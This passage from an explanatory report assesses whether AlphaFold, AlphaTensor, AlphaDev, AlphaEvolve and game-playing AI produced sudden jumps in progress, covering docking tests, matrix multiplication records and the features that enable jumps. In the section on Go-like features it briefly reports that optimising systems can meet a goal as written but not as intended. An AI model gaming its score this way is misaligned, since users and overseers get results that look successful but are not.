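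The most awkward errors are in confident predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues compared around 100 predictions with crystallographic data. Where AlphaFold 2 was very confident, the central carbon atoms were typically 0.6 ångströms from their positions in the crystal structure, but about 10% were more than 2 ångströms away. Both figures are about twice those found between two crystal structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the study, advises treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

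Most structural biologists seem to share this caution. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay critical of the AI industry, quotes a survey from a later version of Hill and Stein's paper. Only 6% of responding structural biologists trusted predictions enough to skip experimental checks always or most of the time.

### Finding drugs with predicted structures

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. In docking, a program tries to fit each of many candidate molecules into a pocket on the protein and ranks them by how well they seem to bind. The shape of the pocket matters far more than the rest of the protein, and a side chain that is 2 ångströms out of place can block it. A prediction with an excellent GDT_TS score can be useless for docking because that score covers only the backbone.

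*How good are AlphaFold models for docking-based virtual screening?* (Scardino et al., 2023) tested 22 proteins that had both AlphaFold 2 and experimental structures. It measured how well four docking programs could pick out molecules known to bind from a mix that included others presumed not to. AlphaFold 2's structures did consistently worse than the experimental ones in all four programs.

Poor docking results can also come from the docking method rather than the predicted structure. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong and colleagues (2022) docked antibacterial compounds into predicted structures of essential bacterial proteins, then measured which compounds blocked 12 of the proteins. The docking scores predicted which compounds worked no better than guessing. Experimental structures gave similar results, so the docking method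 was the main problem.

Both of these tests used known compounds, which can favour experimental structures. Laboratories often solve a protein's structure with a known drug attached, so its pocket already has the right shape for similar molecules. Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran a prospective test in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*. They docked very large libraries of molecules against predicted and experimental structures of two receptors found in the brain, then tested hundreds of the top-ranked molecules in the laboratory. About the same proportion bound for both kinds of structure, and with about the same strength. The predicted pockets differed from the experimental ones, but apparently had shapes that a real receptor can also adopt.

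The test covered only two receptors, both from classes of protein that chemists know well. Still, it is the closest of the three tests to what a drug company does, and it suggests that a predicted structure can be good enough to start a search for a drug. Improving the resulting molecule until it is safe and potent usually requires finer structural detail.

### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules attached to it, including drugs, DNA and RNA. DeepMind replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. The diffusion model starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. It works directly on atoms, so it can also predict the structure of molecules that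 aren't made of amino acids.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 428 proteins with small molecules attached. It placed about 76% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position. Vina, a standard docking program, did so for about 52%, although it had the advantage of starting from the protein's experimental structure.

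DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website with limits on its use, and released the code six months later for non-commercial research. Other groups published their own versions that autumn, including Chai-1 from the start-up Chai Discovery and Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The MIT group's Boltz-2, from 2025, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds. The group reported that these estimates approach the accuracy of detailed physical simulations with at least 1,000 times less computation.

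Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, found that these models' accuracy fell sharply when a molecule attached to its protein in a way unlike anything in the training data. This is a serious limitation for drug discovery, where companies usually want something new.

Isomorphic Labs presented a private successor in February 2026, which it calls its drug design engine. The company says the system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of this kind of generalisation. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) notes that the system also estimates how tightly a compound will bind, which helps chemists decide which compounds are worth making.

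Investors expect a lot from this. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November, the two largest investments in biotechnology that year (Jensen, 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*). The company had positive results from laboratory and animal studies but no drug in human trials. It says its first programmes, in areas including cancer and immune diseases, are heading towards human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

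Other companies' AI-designed drugs are further along. Insilico Medicine reported in 2025 that patients with a fatal lung disease who took the highest dose of its drug rentosertib gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients. Insilico had also used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, so the result is little evidence of how useful predicted structures are.

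### What faster structures can save

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years and that determining the structure of its target takes 5% of that time. Predicting the structure instantly would save at most six months, and less if chemists and biologists could do other work while waiting for the structure.

The result changes if better structures also make success more likely. Suppose that one programme in ten leads to an approved drug. Then:

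programme-years per approved drug = length of a programme ÷ chance of success

| Structure step | Chance of success | Programme length | Programme-years per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10% | 10 years | 100 |
| Instant | 10% | 9.5 years | 95 |
| Six months | 12% | 10 years | 83 |
| Instant | 12% | 9.5 years | 79 |
| Instant | 15% | 9.5 years | 63 |

Raising the chance of success from 10% to just over 10.5% is worth as much as getting protein structures instantly. Failed programmes usually stop early, so the totals are too high, but correcting for this would not change the comparison much. AlphaFold's value for medicine therefore depends much more on whether it helps people choose better targets and molecules than on the time it saves. There is little evidence yet on whether it does. Most drugs that fail in clinical trials fail because they don't help patients enough or because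 they harm them, and knowing the target's shape is of limited help in predicting either.

The effect may also vary widely between proteins around the 5% average. Mohnen and Gans report that a single structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000. In a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the selected proteins reached the public archive. When every attempt to determine a protein's structure has failed, a good prediction may allow a project that nobody would otherwise have started, rather than just saving six months.

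### Delayed, or seldom the bottleneck?

Hill and Stein looked for such new projects in a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to proteins. They found no significant shift by 2024 towards proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold 2. Their estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins in their sample had any such tests and companies keep much of this work secret.

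One interpretation is that the benefits are still on their way. Before a company looks for a drug, it needs to know what a protein does and whether changing it would treat a disease. Biologists had largely ignored many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 revealed, so this groundwork has only started. Hill and Stein found that papers on how these proteins relate to disease rose strongly from 2023, relative to papers on proteins with older structures. They also cite an estimate that drugs could target up to 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. New medicines typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so hardly any based on AlphaFold 2 could have arrived by 2026.

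The less hopeful interpretation is that CASP measured progress on a step that seldom held drug discovery back. After fifty years of work on the proteins that mattered most to medicine, structural biologists already had good structures for many popular targets. For the others, researchers usually lacked knowledge of the biology. The AAUP-NC essay cites a comparison from the later version of Hill and Stein's paper. Patent applications more than double within four or five years after geneticists link a gene to a disease. AlphaFold 2's predictions have been available for about that long, but medical patents showed no significant shift towards the newly revealed proteins up to 2025.

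That comparison makes the second interpretation more convincing for AlphaFold 2's first five years. Knowing a protein's structure gives a company much less reason to start a project than evidence that the protein causes a disease. The growth in disease research could still change this. If it does, binding tests on proteins with newly revealed structures should increase well before any new drug reaches patients. A successful drug from Isomorphic Labs would be weaker evidence, because the company now relies on models that predict how drugs bind, which AlphaFold 2 was not built to do.

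## Have AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve produced similar jumps in algorithm discovery?

DeepMind has also used learning and search to look for faster algorithms. Algorithms suit this approach better than drugs do, because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm gives the right answer and how many steps it takes. AlphaTensor (2022), AlphaDev (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) all set records, but most improvements were only a few percent. Much simpler programs soon matched or beat several of them.

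### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example whenever they run a neural network. If A and B are 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry of their product is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The other three entries follow the same pattern, so the usual method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

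- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries of the answer are then:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Multiplying out c₁₁ gives twelve terms. Ten of them cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is no help when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add. A computer can cut a big matrix into four blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and do the same again inside each block. Two levels of this multiply 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In general, if a method multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications,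 the work for a large N×N matrix grows as:

N^(log R ÷ log n)

The exponent is 3 for the usual method and about 2.807 for Strassen's.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such methods into a one-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. For 2×2 matrices, the board is a 4×4×4 cube with one cell for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer. A cell starts as 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is part of its entry in the answer, and as 0 if not, so the cube starts with eight 1s. Mathematicians call this cube a tensor, a grid of numbers that can have any number of dimensions.

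On each move the player writes down three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and changes every cell of the cube:

new value = old value − uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ

The three lists describe one multiplication. The list u gives the combination of A's entries to use, v gives the combination of B's entries, and w gives where the result goes in the answer. Strassen's algorithm, for instance, computes m₂ by multiplying a₂₁ + a₂₂ by b₁₁, then adds m₂ to c₂₁ and subtracts it from c₂₂. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the move is u = (0, 0, 1, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (0, 0, 1, −1).

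If this move is played first, it clears one of the eight 1s but puts non-zero numbers into three empty cells, so the board looks worse. The other six moves cancel these numbers and clear everything else. If the board ends up empty, the method is correct. The player loses a point for each move, so the highest-scoring game gives the method with the fewest multiplications.

AlphaTensor is a version of AlphaZero that plays this game. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10¹² possible moves, compared with about 250 in Go, so the tree search considers only a sample of moves that the network suggests. Although solving a cube is hard, it is easy to make one from a known list of moves, so Fawzi and colleagues also generated 5 million random puzzles with solutions attached as training data. Training on both these puzzles and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either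 alone. Training took a week, with 64 TPU cores for the network and 1,600 TPU-based processes playing games.

### How long AlphaTensor's records lasted

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The previous record of 49, from applying Strassen's method twice, had stood for 53 years. AlphaTensor did not improve on 49 for ordinary numbers. It did better with some rectangular matrices, cutting the multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined the methods it found to set records for more than 70 larger sizes.

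The 5×5 record modulo 2 lasted three days. AlphaTensor had reduced it from 98 multiplications to 96, and Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} Is Still Not the End*, presented a method with 95. (The odd name comes from the initials of AlphaTensor's authors.)

They explained their approach two months later. It uses no neural network, only random changes to a method that already works. When two multiplications share a factor, part of one can move to the other without changing the answer:

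A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B′⊗C′ = A⊗(B + B′)⊗C + A⊗B′⊗(C′ − C)

Each term here stands for one multiplication, with A, B and C playing the parts of u, v and w. This step, called a flip, leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. But after many flips, two terms may happen to match in two places, and then they merge into one:

A⊗B⊗C + A⊗B⊗C′ = A⊗B⊗(C + C′)

In *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) started from the usual school method and made random flips until some multiplications merged. Their program could make 100 million flips within minutes. It matched the best known result for every size up to 5×5, except 5×5 modulo 2, and beat the record for some. It also found more than 100,000 ways to multiply 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications.

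For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, however, Kauers and Moosbauer's random flips got no lower than 97 multiplications when they started from the school method. They reached 95 only by starting from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm, and that search took seconds.

Later versions of random flipping didn't need this help. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) considered only methods with certain symmetries, which makes the search space far smaller. They reduced the number of multiplications to 93 for 5×5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6×6 matrices, both for ordinary numbers and modulo 2.

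| 5×5 matrices | Modulo 2 | Ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaTensor | 98 | 98 |
| AlphaTensor, October 2022 | 96 | 98 |
| Random flips, end of 2022 | 95 | 97 |
| Random flips, February 2025 | 93 | 93 |

*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) then made the flips much faster, running over a billion steps a second on one GPU. Starting from the school method's 64 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, its program reached AlphaTensor's 47 in all ten runs, in an average of 40 seconds. It also lowered the 7×7 record modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245.

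Comparing 40 seconds with AlphaTensor's week is somewhat unfair, because AlphaTensor learned all the sizes up to 5×5 in one run, on older chips, and nobody knew in 2022 that 47 multiplications were possible. But the gap is so large that a neural network now looks unnecessary for this result. AlphaTensor's more lasting contribution may have been to show that a fifty-year-old record could be beaten, much as AlphaFold 2 showed other groups that accurate structure prediction was possible.

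Whether AlphaTensor broke a trend depends on the metric. The 4×4 record had not moved since 1969, so the past rate of improvement is zero and AI Impacts' formula gives no finite number of years of progress. AlphaTensor removed two of the 49 multiplications, a 4% improvement. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, it also removed two multiplications, and random flips removed three more in the next 28 months. AlphaTensor set no record on the exponent that theorists care about. Its 4×4 method gives 2.778, and theorists already had methods below 2.373, although these are faster only for matrices of astronomical size.

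### AlphaDev and the sorting game

AlphaDev applied the same idea to ordinary computer code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to write short routines that sort a few numbers. These routines matter because programs that sort long lists usually split them into small pieces, and so call a short routine many times.

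AlphaDev writes in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. It starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on test inputs and gives AlphaDev the resulting contents of the processor's memory. AlphaDev scores points for sorting the numbers correctly and for making the program short or fast. As in AlphaTensor, a neural network guides a tree search. Training took at most two days.

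AlphaDev had to beat sorting networks, programs that compare fixed pairs of numbers in a fixed order and swap any pair that is the wrong way round. They avoid branches, which are points where the program can take different paths and the processor loses time if it predicts the wrong one. AlphaDev's most famous discovery removes one instruction from part of the network for three numbers. This part calculated the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B is enough.

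AlphaDev also wrote routines for lists of varying length, such as those with up to five numbers. The table compares the shortest programs, and the last column gives the time saved when AlphaDev optimized for speed rather than length.

| Task | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 | |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 | |
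| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 | |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 | 4% |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 | 5% |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 | 6% |

In 2022 the developers of LLVM's standard library for C++, a programming language that millions of people use, accepted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. It was the first change to this part of the library in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

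The 70% gain is much larger than AlphaDev's advantage over the best human programs because the library had not been using them. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain partly to code without branches and partly to the saved instruction. The program they adapted for five numbers had 43 instructions, only three fewer than a standard sorting network, so removing the branches probably accounts for most of the gain. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already reported significant speed-ups from branch-free sorting networks in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015).

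Others questioned whether AlphaDev's code was the fastest available. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives a straightforward C++ routine for sorting three numbers that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In the author's timings, AlphaDev's version took about 6% longer. The author thinks somebody had very likely written the C++ routine before.

Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind also tested a simpler version of AlphaDev that replaced the neural network with random changes to a program, keeping most changes that helped. Starting from nothing, this version tried up to 31 trillion programs without finding the best ones, which AlphaDev found after trying at most 12 million. But when the random version started from a good existing sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths and used less computing power. AlphaDev did better only on the lists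 of varying length, where a shorter program isn't always faster.

Learned search was therefore very useful for finding a program from scratch and for optimising measured speed, but it was not needed to remove the last instruction from code that people had already written. People usually have working code, so the comparison that starts from existing code is more relevant.

AlphaDev's larger gains came on tasks that had probably received less attention. A routine for reading numbers in Google's data format became about three times faster. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) also reports a 30% speedup on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes for a common hashing routine, which computers use to look up stored data.

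*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested eleven ways of building AlphaDev's sorting networks into standard sorting programs. Networks for exactly six, seven and eight numbers made merge sort faster on lists of 10,000 to a million items, but most of the routines for varying lengths made no significant difference.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

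AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a network trained for one kind of problem. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini, the company's family of large language models. These models can already write code and do a good deal of mathematics, so AlphaEvolve needs no further training for a new problem.

A user provides a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an automatic evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate answer. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

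1. It picks some of the better programs from its pool.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model to change the code.
3. It runs the new program, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. It adds good programs to the pool.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. If the system kept only the top-scoring programs, the pool would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The system can keep several separate pools, called islands, or reserve places for programs that differ in features such as length.

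| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | network trained on tensors | network trained on assembly code | general language model |
| One step | a multiplication | an instruction | an edit to a program |
| Search | tree search | tree search | evolving pool of programs |
| Training for a new problem | about a week | up to two days | none |

AlphaEvolve can improve a program that searches for an answer instead of writing the answer itself, and it did this for matrix multiplication. This gave it more freedom than AlphaTensor, which could use only numbers from a short list DeepMind had chosen in advance, such as the integers from −2 to 2.

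Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on 20%. One of the improvements was on the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, up from the previous best of 592.

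The study with Tao tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It again matched the best known answer in most cases and improved it in several. For some problems, it also turned results for a few sizes into a formula that works for all sizes.

These rates are high, but they can't show that a trend was broken. The researchers chose problems they could express as a program and a score, and some may have had little earlier attention. A new record on a problem that few people have worked on is much weaker evidence of a jump than beating the best Go programs. Most of the problems also have no regular series of past results from which to calculate a rate of progress.

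### The dispute over 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, and so for real numbers too. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only modulo 2, so DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years.

Critics replied that people had long been able to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 46 multiplications. Abraham Waksman published such a method in 1970, and *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) also lists 46 for 4×4 matrices. But these methods assume that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. They therefore fail when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, as they are when Strassen's method is applied repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's 48 has no such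 restriction, so it was a record for building faster methods for large matrices, though not for multiplying a single pair of 4×4 matrices of numbers.

The need for complex numbers was a more practical drawback, because multiplying two of them takes several ordinary multiplications. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) cites a paper from June 2025, a month after the announcement, in which Alexandre Sedoglavic and colleagues give a method that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

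As with AlphaTensor, the long wait for an improvement makes the result look larger than it is. Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2% at each level of recursion and lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792.

### Savings inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient, where even small percentage gains save a lot of money. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. It made FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, up to 32.5% faster.

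Speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part was using, so the 23% and the 1% are consistent if the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaDev's gain shrank in the same way, from 70% on short lists to 1.7% on long ones.

A 1% saving is small compared with the usual pace of progress in training neural networks. At the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, 1% is about a week's progress. AlphaEvolve could still matter a great deal if it finds such savings often, but it would then be contributing to the existing trend rather than producing a sudden jump.

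### Search, model or extra attempts?

AlphaEvolve might succeed because its evolving pool searches well, because the language model has good ideas, or because it gets thousands of attempts. In the system's white paper, Alexander Novikov and colleagues investigated this by running ablations on matrix multiplication and the kissing problem. In one, the model always started from the same initial program instead of building on earlier successes. Others removed background information from the prompt, used only a small language model, or let the system change just one part of the program. Each change made the results worse for the same computing budget, so both the search and the model contributed.

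These tests compare AlphaEvolve with weakened versions of itself, and a different simple method might do better than any of them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tried two simple methods, and both did about as well as the more elaborate systems. The first asks a language model for a solution from scratch many times and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither uses the central idea of evolution, which is to favour high-scoring programs during the search. The first has no settings of its own to tune and the second has three, compared with tens for a typical evolutionary system.

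*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how widely this result applies. It points out that neither baseline consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, in any of the areas tested. The baselines did worse on the paper's own three sets of problems. But it also proposes another simple method, which changes only the program being worked on and not the language model, and reports better results than repeated sampling, evolution or further training. The two papers disagree about which simple method is good enough, but both suggest that a complicated evolutionary system isn't essential.

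Open replications support the same conclusion. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open version, on six of nine with equal budgets. Matching a published record is easier than setting it, since the developers know what score to aim for. Still, other groups needed only months to do this, without access to DeepMind's code.

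AlphaEvolve also lacks AlphaZero's loop, in which the search trains the network. Its pool of programs improves, but its language model doesn't learn from them. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) tested EvoTune, a system that trains the language model during the search on the scores of the programs it writes. The paper compared EvoTune with a version of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that evolves programs without training the model. EvoTune did better for every model, task and budget tested, and in most cases its lead grew as the number of programs rose towards 22,400.

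A better model therefore seems to bring larger gains than a cleverer way of managing the pool. Simple sampling works well because modern language models already make good suggestions, unlike the random changes that DeepMind tried in AlphaDev. With a weaker model, the choice of search method would probably matter more.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had forgotten to state and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. A fair account of where the gains came from would include this work, but none of the ablations or baselines measures it.

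### Results in 2026

AlphaEvolve was a commercial product by July 2026. 钟 (2026) reports in *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线，提供"进化式代码优化即服务"* that any Google Cloud customer can use it on their own code, at a price that depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. Researchers had also applied it to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and to proofs about how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems.

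The largest improvement so far came in November 2026, from teams of AI agents running on Gemini 4. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used them to improve algorithms for quantum computers. According to figures quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), the agents made a calculation for fusion energy 11.8 times less demanding, on a measure that combines the number of operations with the number of qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory. The number of qubits needed fell from 5,650 to 4,338, and a common routine for calculating the arcsine of a number became 290 times faster.

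The evaluator had also changed. AlphaDev tested its sorting programs on sample inputs, which works for lists of five numbers because they have few possible orders. The quantum algorithms came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so they are known to be correct for all inputs.

A factor of 11.8 on a whole calculation is far more than AlphaTensor, AlphaDev or AlphaEvolve achieved on their best-known problems, and it is the best candidate here for a real jump. But quantum algorithms are much younger than sorting or matrix multiplication, and human researchers have often made them much more efficient too. To judge whether the agents beat the trend, we would need a series of earlier resource estimates for the same fusion calculation. It would also be worth trying simple baselines on it, since it took only three days for random flips to beat one of AlphaTensor's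 records.

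## Which features of Go and protein folding allowed sudden gains?

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, given four years after AlphaFold 2's success, Hassabis (2024) listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible combinations to search, a clear measure to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go and protein structure both qualify. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and by one estimate a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

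Chess also meets Hassabis's criteria, but AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead of the trend there. The criteria may explain why learning and search work on a problem, but explaining why progress on it would be sudden requires a longer list of features.

### Six candidates

| Feature | Go | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | yes, the rules decide who won | only for proteins that a laboratory has already solved |
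| Many reliable examples | unlimited self-play | about 170,000 structures and billions of sequences |
| Complete information | yes | no |
| Fixed set of possible answers | yes, about 250 moves per turn | no, atoms can be anywhere |
| Little earlier investment | yes | only in large-scale engineering |
| Small range between useless and excellent | yes | yes |

An automatic score lets a program correct itself millions of times without waiting for a person. Detailed feedback helps even more. The podcast episode *Eric Jang*, about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts Go with a simple way of training language models. In Go, the tree search gives the network a better target for every move. A language model that learns only whether its final answer was right may have to work out which of 100,000 word fragments made the difference. AlphaFold 2 also had detailed feedback, because its training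 measured the error in every atom's position.

The score must also measure what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the creativity behind AlphaGo's best moves can just as easily produce solutions that meet a goal as written but not as intended. This is hardly a problem in Go, where the only aim is to win, but AlphaEvolve's users had to keep adjusting their evaluators.

Complete information helps because a search can work out exactly what follows from each move. AlphaFold 2 lacked complete information, since a protein's sequence doesn't show which other molecules hold the protein in shape. A fixed set of answers also helps, because a policy network can give each one a probability. Protein structures don't form a fixed set, although the sequence does determine which atoms the protein contains and how they connect.

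If few people have worked seriously on a problem, the first well-funded team can make all the easy improvements at once. This explanation fits Go well, because individuals and small university groups wrote nearly all the earlier programs. It fits protein folding only if investment is defined narrowly, as putting many engineers and a large computing budget into one system. Dozens of university groups had spent decades on structure prediction, but none had done that.

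When the range between useless and excellent performance is small, a modest technical gain can change what people use. Hassabis puts the threshold for proteins at an average error of 1 ångström, below which predictions become useful to experimenters. AlphaFold 2's error was just under this threshold, while the next best method's was far above it. In March 2016, the best commercial Go program still needed three handicap stones, a gap large enough to separate losing to champions from beating them. The small range can explain why the effects were sudden, but not why AlphaGo gained 1,200 Elo points, because the Elo scale has no threshold.

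Protein folding lacks complete information, a fixed set of answers and unlimited practice, so a sudden gain doesn't require any of those. It doesn't require a ready-made dataset either, since AlphaGo Zero used none. Go and protein folding share some kind of automatic score, many reliable examples from one source or another, no earlier engineering effort on DeepMind's scale, and a small useful range. Two cases aren't enough to show that any of these shared features is necessary. DeepMind also produced both gains, which may matter more than anything in the table.

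### Other games

Chess has an automatic score, unlimited practice, complete information and a fixed set of moves, but chess programs did not make a large jump. The obvious difference is that people had been improving them intensively for decades.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, tested whether a program needs to know the rules. AlphaZero used them to work out the position after each move in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

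- One turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- One takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored.
- One predicts good moves and the likely result from a hidden state.

The search looks ahead using only predictions of moves, results and points. Training rewards only the accuracy of these predictions, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

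MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with 16 residual blocks in its main network instead of 20. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, though it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Searching helped less in 57 Atari games, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in those games.

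A program can therefore search without the rules, but MuZero still needed a working copy of each game to practise on. It used 20 billion frames per Atari game, about ten and a half years of continuous play at normal speed. A version trained on a hundredth as many frames reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, compared with 2,041% for the full version. Neither result was a jump like AlphaGo's. The previous best program trained on large amounts of data had a median of 1,921%, so MuZero improved on it by 6%. Many groups had been competing on these games for years.

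StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players see only part of the map and act in real time. DeepMind estimates that a StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019. No earlier StarCraft program had come close to the top players. The same year, OpenAI Five, a team of five programs, beat the Dota 2 world champions two games to none.

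Both projects made up for the missing features. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, then trained against a league of varied opponents. OpenAI trained its program for ten months and gave it extra points for things like earning gold, because a win or loss after thousands of actions provides very little feedback. It also restricted the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. There is no good trend to measure either gain against, but both show that a large gain is possible with hidden information. Other methods have beaten professionals at poker and worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go.

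### RNA and driverless cars

RNA is chemically similar to DNA, and many RNA molecules fold into specific shapes. Predicting those shapes is much like predicting protein structure and uses the same kind of score. But structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the Protein Data Bank.

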